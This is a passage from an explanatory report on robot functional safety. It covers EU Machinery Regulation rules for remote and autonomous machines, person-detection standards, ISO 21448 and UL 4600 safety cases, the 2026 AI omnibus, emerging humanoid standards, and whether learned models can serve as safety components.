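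Keeping this distance slows production somewhat. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned system on a factory line that surrounds each part of a robot arm with a sphere. The spheres grow as the arm speeds up, and the system recalculates them every 0.1 s. Safety interventions made total production time 11% longer. A person can walk 16 cm between recalculations, so the reaction time in the formula has to include that interval.

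### Deadlines, lost signals and supervisors

The EU Machinery Regulation contains a rule that resembles an execution lease. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The rule is for machines that a person drives from a distance, and the text does not settle whether it also covers a robot that receives commands from software elsewhere in the building. A lease would be stricter because renewing it requires fresh evidence that the movement is still justified, while a signal that only confirms the connection might satisfy the rule.

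Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a "supervisory function" through which a person can receive alerts and give limited orders. If this function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by making active supervision a condition of every lease, so that a robot cut off from its supervisor stops when its lease expires.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions when it carries out a supervisor's order. If a remote worker told the warehouse robot to drive on, its scanner would still have to be able to stop it.

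The regulation also requires that when a connection fails and returns, the machine must not start unexpectedly, nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command, and it must not drop anything it is holding. An executor that rejects late lease renewals would help prevent unexpected starts. The rule about held objects affects the choice between stop categories, because cutting the power could open a gripper. The regulation allows automatic restarts in automatic mode if they create no hazard, so the warehouse's five restart conditions could comply.

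These rules assume that engineers know how long the machine takes to stop, which they may not for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid working behind a light curtain. The curtain's distance from the robot depends on the total stopping time, which varies with the robot's balance control and where it is in its stride. The study had to use the longest stopping time measured, which may not be the longest that can occur. The robot might also walk towards the curtain, so the study restricts its route and speed.

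A lease for this robot would have the same uncertainty. The executor has to start the fallback early enough for it to finish safely, but nobody has certified a maximum time for a humanoid to sit down or stand still.

### What counts as good enough sensing

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers of autonomous mobile machines can protect people by enclosing the machine's working zone with guards or protective devices, or by fitting the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A machine may need both, depending on the risk assessment. Closing off a site's aisles avoids most of the difficult questions about detection, but the robot then can't share those aisles with staff.

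ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks that share space with people to have person detection at performance level d. Its tests use two cylinders. One is 200 mm across and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path to represent a person lying on the floor. The other is 70 mm across and 400 mm tall and stands upright to represent a leg. A sufficiency test could treat a pass as evidence that the truck detects people at floor level, but not that it detects a worker leaning out from a ladder or a load hanging over the edge of a shelf.

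IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that protect people, including new types and combinations that have no product standard. Broadly, it requires a manufacturer to establish what the sensor can detect, how accurately, and in which surroundings. This is close to what a sufficiency test needs. For example, if the sensing allowance in the separation formula is 0.10 m, the manufacturer should be able to show that the error stays within 0.10 m in dust, sunlight and cold. Engineers at the site still have to work out what sensing each action requires.

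In their study of language models and safety rules, Bajrami and colleagues based five safety rules on protective measures in ISO 10218-2:2025. They note that the robot's depth camera is not safety-rated, and argue that this is acceptable because the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. But the rules for slowing down at 1.0 m and stopping at 0.5 m use distances from that same camera. If it stayed connected but overestimated a person's distance by 0.2 m, the robot would keep moving until the person was 0.3 m away.

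### Hazards without a fault

Performance levels are a poor measure of a detector that misses dark trolleys, because its camera, computer and software may all be working as designed, leaving no failure to count. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which arise because a function is inadequate for some situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way.

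Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual road surface, that turn a limitation into a hazard. They then improve the function or restrict its use, and keep testing for unknown hazardous situations. The standard does not formally apply to a warehouse robot, but its method would work well there. Once engineers learn that fog hides trolleys from the robot, they could exclude fog from its envelope. If the robot fails to detect glass doors, they would expand the set of plausible states in its sufficiency test to include a glass door in a doorway that looks open. The standard would help less with designing a lease, although an investigation might reveal conditions that change too quickly for the lease's existing term.

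UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting of the standard. It lists topics that the argument must address and requires the company to keep checking its assumptions after the product enters service. It does not set a failure rate or prescribe a design.

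For the warehouse robot, each limit would become a claim supported by evidence. The argument might depend on the robot leaving its envelope no more than once in 1,000 trips, its leases rarely expiring while it is moving, and its speed never exceeding what its sensing justifies. If the logs showed ten exits per 1,000 trips, the argument would no longer hold, even if nobody had been hurt. This flexibility suits new kinds of robots, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who reviews the argument. Reviewers can miss a weak assumption in a well-written safety case, whereas a test with a cylinder has a clear result.

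### The rules in late 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Products already on the market under the old directive can stay there. Learned safety components require a stricter assessment, always involving an independent organisation called a notified body. Manufacturers of conventional devices for detecting people can avoid using a notified body if they follow a suitable harmonised standard.

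The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) does not make it entirely clear which learned models fall into the stricter category. It refers to components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but its definitions do not cover "self-evolving". The phrase may cover only models that keep learning after the sale, or it may also cover models that engineers train once and then freeze. The recitals, the introductory notes in the regulation as first published, refer to machines that can learn to perform new actions, which fits the narrower reading better. But a frozen detector can have the same blind spots as one that keeps learning, so there is a good safety argument for treating both alike.

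In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules, such as those on risk management, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

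Industry welcomed the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the digital technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that avoiding a duplicate assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that strict requirements for AI safety components are a necessity, not an administrative burden, because workers can be seriously injured or killed if one fails.

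Whether workers lose protection depends mainly on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. The move itself does not delay these requirements, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products now also start on 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before that, the Machinery Regulation will apply to learned safety components in machinery without the additional AI requirements, so notified bodies will have to judge these components with little detailed guidance.

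The standards also leave a gap for robots that must balance. ISO's planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged and four-legged robots and other machines that could fall over without power. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. She expects publication around May 2028, which she considers fast for a standard.

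Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine, reports that none of five relevant ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots was available when the guide was written. A company that sells a walking robot in Europe in 2027 will thus have no dedicated standard to follow and will have to use more general ones to show that it meets the law. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

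China is planning a much larger set of standards for humanoid robots. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance. The ministry invited comments until 23 September 2026.

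The draft is a programme for writing standards, so a manufacturer cannot yet design a robot to it. Two of its proposals could eventually affect operating envelopes: a common method for grading what a humanoid can do, and requirements for how well it copes with different industrial surroundings. A capability grade could help a site decide which limits are realistic, but it would not be an operating envelope because it would not establish what the robot may do at that site.

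### May a learned model perform a safety function?

Many safety engineers hold that a learned model should never be the component that keeps people safe. It may plan the work, but a simpler, certified system must be able to stop it. The main reason is that a learned model's failure rate is hard to prove. Testing alone would take about three million hours to support level d.

The older standards also leave little room for learned models. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels, and its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at every level except the lowest. That recommendation was not written with modern neural networks in mind, so it is better evidence of long-standing caution than of what present models can do.

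Bajrami and colleagues recommend enforcing hard limits outside the language model. They argue that a model which can't reliably obey a numerical limit should not be trusted with vaguer goals either. Delay is also a problem. To account for messages travelling to the cloud and back, their test allowed a model 0.5 s to stop the robot after its camera disconnected, and a person can walk 0.8 m in that time.

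ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is less absolute. It distinguishes AI systems that make decisions within a safety function from those separate enough that their mistakes cannot affect it. It also considers how far existing methods can assure the technology used. A small model with a narrow task may be justifiable, while a large one with open-ended inputs may not be. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to build on it.

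Critics of strict separation can point out that certified sensors miss hazards too. A typical safety laser scanner measures distance in one horizontal plane near the floor. It may not detect an arm reaching down from above, and it can't tell that a worker is about to step off a ladder or that a robot is holding a knife by the wrong end. If only a learned model can recognise such a hazard, removing the model from the safety system would not make anyone safer.

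Much of the disagreement disappears if the model can only make the robot more cautious. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner treats every object as a person who might walk towards the robot. A learned camera system could slow the robot further when it detects someone on a ladder. If the camera system misses the person, the robot is no less safe than with the scanner alone, provided that staff have not raised its other limits because they trust the camera. Needless stops can still be dangerous if a robot might fall or lose its load.

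The requirements change when the model makes the robot less cautious. With the scanner alone, the robot must slow to 0.84 m/s when it is 2.0 m from a pallet, because the pallet might be a person. If a camera correctly identifies the pallet, the robot could continue at 1.2 m/s, since it needs only 1.07 m for a stationary object, including the same three allowances. But if the camera mistakes a person walking towards the robot for a pallet, the robot needs 2.67 m and has only 2.0 m. The camera's classification is therefore part of a safety function and would have to meet level d.

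The illustrative warehouse envelope has this problem because its lower speed limit near people relies on a camera-based detector. The site would have to prove the detector is reliable enough for a safety function, unless the robot slows down near every object.

For a humanoid, separation may not be possible. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses parts capable of level e for its sensors and safety controller, and claims that an assessor could evaluate that side of the system with established methods. It makes no such claim for the complete robot and gives no validated failure rate for the part that has to react to a stop command. That part includes the balance control, which has to keep the robot from falling on a person when it stops and may itself be a learned model.

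A wheeled robot with a learned planner can already have a certified stop, because its brakes work the same way whatever the planner outputs. For a walking robot, engineers will need either a proven way to assess learned balance control or a mechanism that makes a fall harmless. Until then, a factory can keep people farther away than the robot could reach or fall.
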